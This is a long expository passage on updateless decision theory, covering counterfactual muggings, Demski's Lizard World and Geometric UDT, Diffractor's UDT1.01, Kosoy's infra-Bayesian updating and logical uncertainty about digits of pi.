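Suppose Omega lets the agent in the mugging answer either before or after seeing the coin. If the agent answers before looking, its answer determines what happens in both the heads and tails cases. Agreeing to pay on tails has an expected value of $4,950, so an updating agent agrees. If it looks first, it will refuse to pay after tails, so it gets nothing in either case.

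| | Answers before looking | Looks, then answers |
|---|---|---|
| Updating agent | $4,950 | $0 |
| Updateless agent | $4,950 | $4,950 |

Being able to see the coin therefore costs an updating agent $4,950, and it would pay any smaller sum to keep the coin covered. A binding commitment was worth the same amount to it, because an agent that can't see the coin can't go back on its answer when the coin lands tails. Similarly, if Alice updates in the card game, she would pay up to 25 cents to leave her card face down, as long as Bob knew she hadn't looked.

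Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the agent's choice after tails doesn't affect its prospects after heads. An updateless agent loses nothing by looking, because its policy already specifies what to do for each thing it might see.

### Learning a fact and acting on it

Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with a principle that is close to choosing a policy. They advise an agent to make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The available plans include plans that ignore the answer, such as "decline the bet whatever the answer". The agent can therefore always reproduce the act it would have chosen without the question, so it can't do worse by its own present standards. It needn't learn the answer, since it could program a computer to place a bet according to a fact that it will never find out.

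Ye reaches a similar conclusion by treating free evidence as a source of new plans. Someone who checks a weather forecast can still plan to take an umbrella whatever it says, but can now also plan to take one only if it predicts rain. Having more plans can't hurt an agent that is certain to follow whichever one looked best at the start. Ye acknowledges that many philosophers reject this kind of resolve and think a rational agent should treat each later choice as a new problem. Such an agent may therefore have reason to avoid evidence.

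Ye sets aside problems in which the state of the world depends on the agent's acts, but the reasoning extends to an updateless agent in the mugging. It requires only that learning a fact and ignoring it be worth as much as never learning it. This condition fails in the case of the predictor with the two boxes, because she leaves $2 for people she expects to stay away from the window and only $1 for people she expects to look, even if they would ignore what they saw. An updateless agent that evaluates policies by ordinary conditional expectation therefore also stays away.

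In his 2024 exchange with Soto, Yudkowsky claimed that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes it just for knowing. The perverse agent would have to give up something of its own to do so.

Soto conceded that he had perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents as scared of information, but maintained that they still have to decide which facts their acts should depend on. An agent whose acts depend on more facts can respond better to some situations, but gives other agents more ways to exploit it. The right choice can depend on small details of how a predictor thinks.

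### A mugging with sample flips

Demski and colleagues construct a case that isolates one such detail. They use smaller stakes and swap the roles of heads and tails, so that Omega asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent's prior treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega flips the coin several times while the agent watches. The agent must then decide whether those flips should affect its willingness to pay.

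In one version, Omega considers what the agent would do after the particular flips it saw. Let *q* be the probability of heads on the final toss, given those flips. A policy of paying after this sample is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × $100 > *q* × $10,

or when *q* is below 10/11. With this prior, *h* heads in *n* flips make *q* equal to (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten flips, the agent should therefore pay if it has seen nine heads, which make *q* 10/12, and refuse if it has seen ten, which make *q* 11/12.

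In the other version, Omega averages over every sample the agent might have seen. After tails, it gives the agent the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Paying after ten heads now also increases the chance of winning after every other sample. Per unit of a sample's prior probability, paying after that sample has an expected cost of $10*q*, which is at most $10. The expected gain is 0.5 × $100 = $50, because the prior probability of tails on the final toss is one half, so the agent should pay regardless of which sample it sees.

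With ten sample flips, the two best policies have these expected values:

| Policy | Omega considers the flips seen | Omega averages over all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Pay unless all ten flips were heads | $45.08 | $41.29 |

Both agents see the same flips and have the same prior. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 behaves as if it had updated on information exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that information into account. In the first version, Omega's forecast depends on the sample flips, and so does the agent's willingness to pay. The forecast doesn't depend on the final toss in either version, and the agent never treats that toss as settled, even after seeing the coin land heads.

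To give a more general condition, they divide the agent's prospects into branches, one for each thing it might observe. The agent will act in a branch as if it had updated if its choice there has almost no effect on how well it does in other branches or on how probable the branches are. The walker with the barometer meets this condition, as do most people in most decisions. An updateless agent therefore ignores evidence only when it thinks it has a reason to.

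However, the agent needs to know which version it is playing, and the puzzle gives it that information. An agent that has to guess gains about 8 cents a game by refusing after ten heads if Omega considers the flips seen, but loses $3.71 if Omega averages over all samples. It should let the flips affect its choice only if it is at least 98% confident that Omega considers them too.

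## Whether an updateless agent can learn

An updateless agent that would pay Omega after seeing nine heads in sample flips, but refuses after ten, behaves as though it had learned something about the coin. Most of what we call learning can likewise come from a policy that assigns different acts to different evidence.

Suppose a traveller will spend ten days beside two wells. One has water, worth 1 a day to her, and the other is dry. Her prior gives each well an even chance of having water. Always using the left well has an expected value of 5. Trying the left well on the first day, then staying if it has water and switching if it doesn't, has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. An updateless traveller adopts the second policy, so she behaves just as a traveller who updates would. Her choices meet the condition that Demski and colleagues identified, that what she does in one branch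 has almost no effect on the others. Her plan for a dry left well doesn't affect how much she drinks if the left well has water.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that agents will often fail this condition if their priors are broad enough to learn from. Decision puzzles obscure this difficulty because they supply the right probabilities along with the rules. A real agent would have to discover that it was in a counterfactual mugging, and nothing else in its prior could give it a reason to act differently. The second requirement is hard for an updateless agent to meet because, when comparing policies, it still counts possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

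### One coin, every week

In Demski's first example, Omega tosses a coin once. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in each week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

Judged by the prior, every weekly request is as good a bargain as the first. Over a hundred weeks, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000. (Demski discounts later payments so that the endless sum stays finite.) Paying in only some weeks has an expected value between those of always paying and never paying, so UDT recommends paying every time. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000, although it has known for almost two years that the result that would have earned it the $1,000,000 didn't happen.

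If Omega tossed a fresh coin each week, paying would have the same expected value, but over a hundred weeks the agent would lose money only if every coin landed tails, because a single head brings in more ($10,000) than the other 99 weeks can cost. With one coin for all the weeks, the agent has an even chance of losing money every week.

Some readers were happy to keep paying, and one observed that the case is much like a single mugging with a recurring fee. Dai saw nothing wrong with UDT's answer either. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that the next example makes the point better.

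### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it lives on Earth and a 50% chance that it lives in a world run by lizards. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They give a reward worth *R* to anyone whose policy, leaving their own offer aside, is the one an updating agent would follow. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100.

Under the prior, a policy of paying gains 0.5 × $4,950 from Omega and loses 0.5 × *R* from the lizards, so the agent refuses if *R* is greater than $4,950. It will also follow the updating agent's advice in every other problem on Earth where the stakes are too small to outweigh the reward. Seeing that it isn't in Lizard World makes no difference, because the lizards' reward depends on its policy, which includes what it would do on Earth.

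A smaller probability helps only if the reward is limited. At one chance in a million, a reward of about $5 billion has the same effect. The agent can't leave such worlds out of its prior, because it can learn that a hypothesis is true only if its prior gave the hypothesis some weight. Designers therefore like broad priors, such as the *Solomonoff distribution*, which gives more weight to worlds that short programs can describe. It includes many strange worlds, including some where the agent's reward depends on what it would do here.

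One reader replied that the strange worlds' effects might cancel out, since for every world that rewards an act there could be another that punishes it. Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the danger, but saw no reason to expect the effects to cancel exactly. Unless the designer has dealt with the problem, an agent with a broad prior will probably meet many situations in which imaginary worlds influence it more than anything it knows about its own world.

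Dai doubted that the problem has much to do with learning. An updating agent might believe in a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give very little weight to either this hypothesis or Lizard World. Demski thinks UDT is significantly worse off. One clear difference is that the apple hypothesis keeps its weight for an updating agent only as long as it predicts everyday life as well as its rivals do. Lizard World has already failed that test for anyone on Earth, but an updateless agent still gives it its original weight.

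A defender of UDT can answer that the agent departs from what looks best locally only when its prior contains a good reason to. Demski replies that a "prior reason" isn't necessarily a "good reason", because a broad prior is only a starting point. The defender may add that any agent must regard its own probabilities as the best available, but this holds only against alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice can trust Bob's opinion over hers without knowing what it is, if she knows that he has seen more. She can trust her own later opinion for the same reason. The defender would want her to treat that later opinion as another observation and plan for every form it might take, which may be impossible if her later beliefs are as complicated as everything she can now think about.

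### Values that reach into other worlds

The same conflict arises when an agent has to learn what to value. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines that people are about to switch on a superintelligent machine and have narrowed human values to two equally likely candidates, a love of puppies and a love of rainbows. The machine will find out which is correct within three seconds. If people love rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they love puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one they don't love is worth nothing.

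| Policy | Each candidate values its own world only | Each candidate values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to love | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless machine finds out what people love and makes that, as anyone would hope. In the last column, people who love rainbows also want rainbows in the possible world where people love puppies. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if people love rainbows and nothing otherwise. This policy has the best average, so the machine makes rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

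A researcher who writes as Diffractor discovered such hypotheses and named them "nosy neighbours". They can cause trouble even with less weight on the other world. If each hypothesis gives the other world a fraction *k* of the weight it gives its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + *k*), while making what people love is still worth 95. The machine therefore ignores its evidence once *k* is above 0.9. If puppies were worth only 20, it would ignore its evidence once *k* was above 0.2.

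The value of one world can depend on what happens in another, because a world can contain facts about other worlds. Somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics arguably includes a description of both. A person who cares about patterns in the Game of Life (a mathematical grid that evolves by simple rules) even when no computer is running it already has values of this kind. An agent's beliefs can also make one world's value depend on another, for example if the agent thinks that Omega will create or destroy puppies here according to what the machine would have done there.

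One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct under these assumptions, since neither candidate utility function depends on which world it is in and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski accepts this if "50% puppies, 50% rainbows" describes what people want. If it describes their uncertainty about what they want, Demski would rather have a guarantee that holds whichever candidate is true than the best average over both. Standard expected utility theory supports the reader. Demski's preference makes sense to someone who regards a universe full of the wrong thing as an avoidable catastrophe and won't risk it for a higher average.

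### Two criteria for learning

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the probabilities it would hold if it updated on everything it had observed up to time *n*. Demski's essay defines two ways in which an agent might be both updateless and able to learn:

- *Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's acts maximise expected utility by Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) keeps growing without limit.

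Eventual Learning amounts to updating after a delay. Suppose *f*(*t*) is the square root of *t*, rounded down, and time runs in weeks. The agent's observations from week 10 then enter its prior in week 100. If Omega first asks for money in week 10 and always uses the same coin, the agent pays $9,000 over 90 weeks and refuses from then on. If the coin had landed heads, this policy would have earned it $900,000. If Omega tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent can keep paying indefinitely, because the latest toss is never in its prior when it chooses.

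The agent gives up agreement with its earlier self. In week 10, it would prefer to commit itself to keep paying after week 100, and it would rewrite its program to do so if it could. The definition also leaves the length of the delay open. If *f*(*t*) equals *t*, there is no delay, and the agent never pays. Demski wants it to learn slowly enough to pay when the coin flips are recent, and doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

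Learning-UDT can leave the agent's decision rule unchanged, but it restricts the prior. If the agent follows UDT with P₀ and must also end up acting as each later Pₙ recommends, then P₀ can't give much weight to Lizard World or to a coin that matters forever. Anyone who imposes this restriction has to explain why we should expect the world to fit it. Demski concedes that such cases could occur, and compares the restriction to the assumption, common in learning theory, that no mistake is fatal. An agent with limited computing power might also satisfy the restriction automatically, since it can believe in only finitely many connections between branches at once. In 2024 Demski left open whether any prior could satisfy the restriction and still be rich enough for an agent to learn about problems such as the counterfactual mugging.

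An updateless theorist may object that agents who give up old commitments will want to rewrite themselves. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids this problem. Demski and colleagues sketched theorems in 2025 that weaken this reply, but the theorems rely on fairness assumptions. A very broad prior may violate those assumptions because it will include worlds that reward agents for rewriting themselves.

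Soto thinks that no criterion lets an agent both learn from a fact and keep the strategic benefits of ignoring it. An agent facing many identical muggings can pay in some and refuse in others, but in each one it either lets the result affect its act or doesn't. Demski replied that one can still want some of each benefit. Neither denied the trade-off, but Soto would study which facts are safe to learn in the human situation, while Demski still hopes for general results about how to design an agent.

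### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski treating the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation. For example, representatives of the heads and tails branches would agree on how often to pay Omega. Demski's essay uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

Suppose Omega will ask five times about the same coin, and each branch starts with $500 but would end up with nothing if the talks failed.

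| Times the agent pays | Heads branch ends with | Tails branch ends with | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best agreement is to pay twice, whereas an agent maximising the average would pay all five times and an updating agent would never pay. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy. In the mugging as it stands, the agent in the tails branch only loses by paying, and the agent in the heads branch can offer it nothing in return, so the payments would have to be part of some larger bargain.

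*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite proposal. The parties are now hypotheses, and if they reach no agreement the agent does what an updating agent would do. It then looks for the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. (As a reader pointed out, the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number.)

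With the nosy candidates, the fallback is to make whatever people turn out to love. Every rainbow gained is a puppy lost, so no policy makes both candidates better off, and the all-rainbow policy is ruled out because the puppy candidate would lose everything. The candidates could bargain if each world were three times better at producing the other world's favourite. The rainbow world could then make 100 worth of rainbows or 270 worth of puppies, and the puppy world 90 worth of puppies or 300 worth of rainbows. If each world made the other's favourite, the rainbow candidate would go from 100 to 300 and the puppy candidate from 90 to 270, gains that an updating machine would miss.

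The agent still maximises expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior to distinguish it from the "honest" prior, which describes the agent's beliefs. But one pair of exactly opposed hypotheses is enough to make the method fail. Any gain to one is a loss to the other, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero, and the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a bargain that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

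Lizard World seems to cause a similar deadlock. The fallback already earns the lizards' full reward, so any policy that pays Omega on Earth would reduce that reward, and nothing on Earth could compensate the lizards. The product rule would then block every payment, however improbable the lizards were. Demski suggests that the policy might need to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. That would help if the designer could keep the lizards out of the coalition.

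### Trials that cannot be undone

Agents usually learn what an act does by trying it. An updateless agent decides which acts to try when it chooses its policy, using its prior to judge whether each trial is worth the risk.

Suppose the traveller knows that the left well gives cloudy water worth 0.5 a day. The right well is either clean and worth 1 a day, or poisonous, in which case one drink is worth −100 and ends her trip. If her prior probability of poison is *p*, using the right well for all ten days has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, while using the left one is worth 5. She should try the right well only if *p* is below 1/22, or about 4.5%. If her prior is 5% and the well is in fact clean, she drinks cloudy water for ten days and never learns that the right well was safe.

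An updating traveller would do the same, so the problem isn't unique to UDT. But the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Demski's essay, writes that an agent that stays loyal for ever to a world it isn't in can't fully learn about the one it is in, just as an agent that is careful about irreversible mistakes has to rely on its prior and so can't learn about every opportunity.

Counterfactual muggings also make learning harder, because the benefit of paying after tails comes in a branch that the agent doesn't see. The agent can check whether heads brings in $10,000 if Omega flips a coin each week, but if Omega keeps using the result of a single flip, no number of payments will show whether it would have kept its word. A broad prior can also contain worlds that reward one exact policy and punish any departure from it, however late. No amount of evidence can rule out these worlds, since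 the agent can always suppose that the punishment happens in a branch it doesn't see.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski had proposed a design for a learning agent some years earlier, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent uses a *logical inductor*, a program whose probabilities for mathematical statements improve as it runs. To make its *n*th decision, it proceeds as follows:

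1. It runs the inductor for a short time, *f*(*n*).
2. Using these early beliefs, it chooses a policy with high expected utility from a list of programs. Occasionally it picks one at random instead, to explore.
3. It runs the inductor for the full time, *n*, and gives the resulting beliefs to the chosen program, which returns an act.

If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n* to base 2, the agent chooses a policy for its millionth decision after about 20 steps of thinking and applies it after a million steps. It is updateless about whatever it works out in between, but its policy can still use that knowledge. The beliefs it uses to choose the policy improve as *n* grows, so the agent doesn't defer to its first guesses forever.

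Demski argues, partly in outline, that such an agent converges to the right answer in several puzzles. It pays in a counterfactual mugging where the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact too hard to settle in time *f*(*n*). It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor has less computing power than the agent but enough time to reproduce the step that selects the policy.

The design also handles a blackmail puzzle in which your house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000. A predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you would pay the $100 the letter asks for. People who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average. People who would refuse lose $100 on average, all of it from termites. The agent learns to refuse, because paying doesn't change the chance of termites.

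All these results concern the long run, and they depend on *f*. If *f* grows slowly, the agent can ignore more harmful facts, but it chooses its policies from cruder beliefs and takes longer to become sensible. Demski offered no principled way to choose how fast *f* should grow and called the design a "dirty trick". Richard Ngo later suggested having an early stage choose how to choose the policy. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried such extra stages, which gave more protection against harmful facts but also let a very ignorant stage make more of the decisions.

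Exploration makes the design fail in one case. The agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as part of a random trial. Suppose the agent had an early proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when exploring, and crossing would indeed lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this conditional can also prove that crossing leads to 0. It therefore crosses only in random trials, when the troll blows up the bridge. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted this argument, and Demski agreed that it needed checking. If the argument is right, slowing *f* down only delays the failure.

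### UDT1.01

*UDT1.01*, a series of posts by Diffractor (2024), asks which worlds an updateless agent could learn about at all. Suppose an agent has two possible acts and two possible observations at each of ten steps, and every observation may depend on its whole policy. Describing one such environment completely would take a 312-digit number of parameters, which is more than any agent could learn from experience. For every policy the agent might adopt, there is also an environment in which that policy does badly. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress requires a smaller class of environments, and that anyone who finds a prior with good properties will have restricted the class, explicitly or not.

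Diffractor's main restriction is that influences are additive. If the agent changes what it does in one situation, the probability of an observation elsewhere changes by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of its policy. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains that the ten-step environment then takes about two million numbers to describe. If the agent tracks only how each later act affects the utility it now expects, about two thousand numbers are enough.

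Under this restriction, one can measure how strongly old commitments should bind the agent. Diffractor compares the probability of reaching a situation with how much an act there shifts the probabilities of early events. If the agent had a 3% chance of reaching the situation and its act shifts the early probabilities by only 0.1%, the later consequences will usually matter more, and it will behave much as if it had updated. If the figures are reversed, the early commitment will usually matter more. Because probabilities must stay between zero and one, the total influence on any early event is limited. The agent can therefore expect to outgrow most of its early mistakes, except perhaps in histories that it had thought very unlikely. Lizard World, which could influence every later decision, exceeds the limit.

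The decision rule adds up the effects of an act, but uses the beliefs of different selves to estimate them:

| Effect of the act | Whose estimate the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On the future | Its present self's |
| On its own past, through a prediction | That of the past self whose prospects the prediction affected |
| On branches it didn't enter | That of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would enter |

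A fourth term corrects for cases where the past self expected the later one to misjudge, for example because a simple-minded opponent can see commitments but can't predict choices. In the mugging, the agent consults what it knew just before the toss, so its designer doesn't have to choose a date for its prior. It pays if it had good reason to think the coin fair and refuses if the predictor's record had revealed a trick coin. An agent may also break a promise it made when one life was at stake if keeping it would now do far more harm than anyone had foreseen.

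Diffractor's main result is that, for any way of deciding and any observation the agent could have planned for, mixing in a little UDT1.01 at that observation improves the agent's prospects at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. Diffractor describes the assumptions behind the proof as concerningly strong, and a series of small improvements needn't lead to the best policy. In the problem with the red and green buttons, an agent that doubts it will press green on the other try expects to do better by pressing red slightly more often. Small improvements would therefore move it towards the $5 policy and away from the $10 one.

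The rule also requires the agent to consult its past self about questions it had not considered at the time. Its old beliefs therefore have to be a procedure it can run later, with only a little extra thinking time for each question. *UDT1.01* describes a logical inductor that can answer this way, but Diffractor couldn't get the decision rule to run on it. In December 2025, the series index listed five of the ten planned posts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

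### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian* approach replaces the single prior with a set of possible environments. The agent ranks each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set:

score(π) = min over *e* in Ψ of E[*U* | π, *e*],

where Ψ is the set, *e* is an environment and *U* is utility. Each environment responds only to what the agent does. But the worst one may differ from policy to policy, so the minimum can stand in for a predictor. If a prize may be behind either of two doors, always opening the left door scores zero, because in the worst case the prize is on the right. Tossing a coin to choose a door wins half the time wherever the prize is.

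Updating usually causes trouble for agents that plan for the worst. A version of the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows why. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win $90. Otherwise, you learn only that it isn't yellow, and you bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth $60 on average whatever the proportions, since all 60 black and yellow balls win. Planning to bet on red is worth only $30 on average if there are no yellow balls.

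Now you hear that the ball isn't yellow. If you update each possibility in the ordinary way, betting on black is worth nothing in the worst case, where the urn has no black balls. Betting on red is worth at least $30, so you abandon your plan.

Kosoy's update rule keeps two further quantities for each environment: the probability of having reached this observation, and the expected utility from the branches where the agent didn't reach it. Suppose there are *B* black balls. You then had a (30 + *B*)/90 chance of hearing "not yellow", and the yellow branch contributes $(60 − *B*) to your prospects. The two bets are worth

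black: $*B* + $(60 − *B*) = $60

red: $30 + $(60 − *B*) = $(90 − *B*)

and the second falls to $30 when *B* is 60. You still bet on black. The yellow branch hasn't happened, but leaving it out is what made you change your mind.

Under this rule, the earlier and later selves always agree, a general result that Diffractor calls a "surprisingly trivial theorem". To apply the rule, the agent has to know what its policy would have done in the branches it didn't enter, but not what it will do from now on. An updateless agent with a fixed prior makes the same comparison, so the rule by itself doesn't settle how an agent should learn. If the set contains an environment in which every policy does terribly, the minimum doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

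Learning theorists therefore add a standard based on *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of what the best policy for its environment would have achieved. A *regret bound* is an upper limit on that shortfall, and an agent learns in this sense if its average regret shrinks towards zero. No agent can do this in every environment, because one that doesn't yet know which well is poisoned may die from its first drink.

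Commenting on Demski's essay, Kosoy accepts that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. Kosoy would have the agent rely on an infra-Bayesian prior about physics but learn about logic from experience. Kosoy has a formal no-regret criterion for such agents and believes it implies something like Eventual Learning, but as of 2024 had yet to prove this.

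## Uncertainty about mathematics

Kosoy proposes that an agent treat facts about logic differently from facts about physics. The counterfactual mugging can test this idea if Omega replaces the coin with a piece of arithmetic. The agent then faces *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. For example, it may know how to calculate a distant digit of pi without knowing whether the digit is even. Standard decision theory does not account for this kind of uncertainty. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the dominant theories assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation.

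### A digit in place of the coin

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. The terms are the same as in the coin version, with an odd digit in place of heads. An agent that has not calculated the digit thinks even and odd are equally likely, so a policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950.

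Unlike a coin toss, the 10,000th digit of pi could not have turned out differently, so the branch where it is odd and Omega hands over the prize is contradictory. The agent can also calculate the digit itself, without Omega telling it the result. And it is hard to say which moment counts as "before", since a coin lands at a particular time, while one agent may calculate a digit years before another does. No agent can choose its policy before doing any calculation, because comparing policies is itself a calculation.

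Nesov was answering a commenter who thought the agent should work out the digit, then refuse to pay if it is even and agree if it is odd. Suppose Omega uses the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. If Omega makes its forecast by running the agent's program, the program computes that the digit is odd and outputs "pay", so the agent gets $10,000. With an even digit the agent would have kept its $100, so it seems to do well in both cases.

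Nesov's reply is that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were even, so it alters the program before running it:

```
def answer():
    if digit_of_pi(10001) % 2 == 0:   # Omega puts True here
        return "refuse"
    return "pay"
```

The altered program refuses, and the agent gets nothing. Omega could also treat the position of the digit as the thing that might have been different, and put 10,000 in place of 10,001. When the digit is in fact 5, the agent's winnings depend on the method:

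| How Omega makes its forecast | Agent calculates, and refuses if even | Agent always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the program unchanged | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Replaces the test with "true" | $0 | $10,000 |
| Replaces 10,001 with 10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

One reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, which is also even. The reader thought there was no objective answer to what a program would do if 0 were odd. Omega's answer would depend on how Omega worked, and an agent that knew this could rearrange its own code to get the prize. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from a single procedure, which Omega can find and replace, whereas its knowledge of which small numbers are even is spread throughout its thinking.

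Omega could avoid the surgery by telling the agent that the digit is even and seeing what it does, since every program has a definite response to a given input. But an agent with enough computing power may check the digit itself. A reader of another LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, objected that nobody can say what you would have done after verifying that an odd digit is even. Dai suggested that an agent whose calculation comes out even may be either the original program or Omega's altered copy, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit.

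### Whether to treat the digit like a coin

The best argument for paying concerns an AI that has to write another program. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. The program will face the mugging, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Saying yes means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and anyone who thinks the two equally likely should take it.

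The program could also be the AI's own later self. If the later self calculates the digit and refuses, it does what its earlier self would have programmed it not to do. To avoid this conflict, the agent would need a *logical prior*, a fixed set of weights on mathematical possibilities that it keeps using even after it knows the answer.

But by then the digit may be as obvious to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4, and paying would mean sacrificing money for the sake of a world where 2 + 2 = 5. A fixed logical prior also preserves mistakes. Suppose the agent gave a 5% chance to 91 being prime when it had barely begun to think, although 91 is 7 × 13. Omega now asks for $100 every week because 91 is not prime, and says it would have paid the agent $10,000 a week if it were. At these stakes, a 5% chance is enough to make paying the better policy, so the agent's early arithmetic mistake makes it pay every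 week forever.

Interpreting the weights as degrees of caring doesn't obviously help. One reader objected that an agent can care about worlds, or even abstract structures, but that a false statement about arithmetic is only a faulty description and gives the agent nothing to care about. Another suggested that a digit can stand in for a coin only if it is hard to calculate. No agent would have committed itself to pay on the chance that 1 is not equal to 1, because it would already have known that they are equal. This limits the argument for paying to facts that the earlier self could not settle, but these may include simple ones, such as the factors of 91, if the earlier self calculated too slowly.

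*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that an agent should pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, but calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it. Suppose a stranger offers the agent $100 for correctly saying whether the billionth digit is even. If the agent gives "even" and "odd" fixed weights of one half, each answer is worth $50. An agent that compares only those two answers will guess, although it could calculate the digit and be sure of the money.

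The workshop's algorithm therefore compares programs the agent could run rather than answers it could give. It puts weight on two theories, ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit is odd". One theory is inconsistent, but the proof of this is long. The algorithm samples proofs at random from both theories, favouring short ones, and uses them to estimate what each program would earn. Both theories have a short proof that a program that calculates and reports the digit will win the $100, so that program beats guessing. In the mugging, a program that pays loses $100 under one theory and gains $10,000 under the other, so the agent pays. Somebody has to supply suitable weights, and with the wrong ones the agent would also pay in a mugging that depended on whether 91 is prime.

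Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why uncertainty about calculations is harder to handle than uncertainty about coin flips. In the usual models of UDT, the agent is logically omniscient from the start, so its earliest self can choose a policy that later selves follow without further reasoning. According to *Embedded Agency*, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. When an agent learns mathematics over time, its later selves are smarter than the earliest one, which chooses the policy. The earliest self can't store a response to every calculation they might make, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run and hand over control to an agent it doesn't understand.

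Garrabrant calls this *robust delegation* and compares it to people trying to direct an AI more capable than they are. People start with the advantage of designing the AI, but may find it hard to keep control. The agent's selves can avoid ever disagreeing only if one decision-maker stays in charge throughout. That decision-maker must be simple enough for the earliest self to run, and the powerful later selves must still work on its behalf.

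### Using calculations but not observations

An agent could avoid most of this by being updateless only about what it observes, as one of Soto's readers suggested. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin lands tails, but refuses once it has calculated that a digit is even. The reader argued that the rule never discourages clear thinking and still lets agents cooperate in the predictor problems that are likely to arise. The agent loses money in muggings about mathematics, but the reader expected these to be rare. An agent that foresaw one could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent to handle the mugging.

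The claim about clear thinking needs an exception. Suppose the agent expects a mugging that depends on whether a digit it hasn't yet calculated is odd or even. If it calculates the digit, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even, and a predictor that takes this into account will give it nothing when the digit is odd. Calculating the digit therefore costs the agent $4,950 on average, so it would pay to be prevented from doing so, like the updating agent that wanted the coin covered.

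Soto replied that no sharp line separates calculations from observations, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of logic and truths of fact. Suppose two agents know the 10,000th digit of pi, one because it calculated the digit and the other because it read it in a printed table. Under the proposed rule, the first refuses to pay, and the second pays unless it also does the calculation. A reader of the earlier post on logical probabilities gave an example in the other direction, an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Anyone who solves the problem can open the safe, so being unsure of the fact feels just like being unsure of the mathematics.

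Soto's critic answered that a designer can separate observations from calculation by specifying a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, then counting everything the agent does internally as calculation. This gives each agent a definite rule, but the agent with the table and the agent with the calculation still behave differently.

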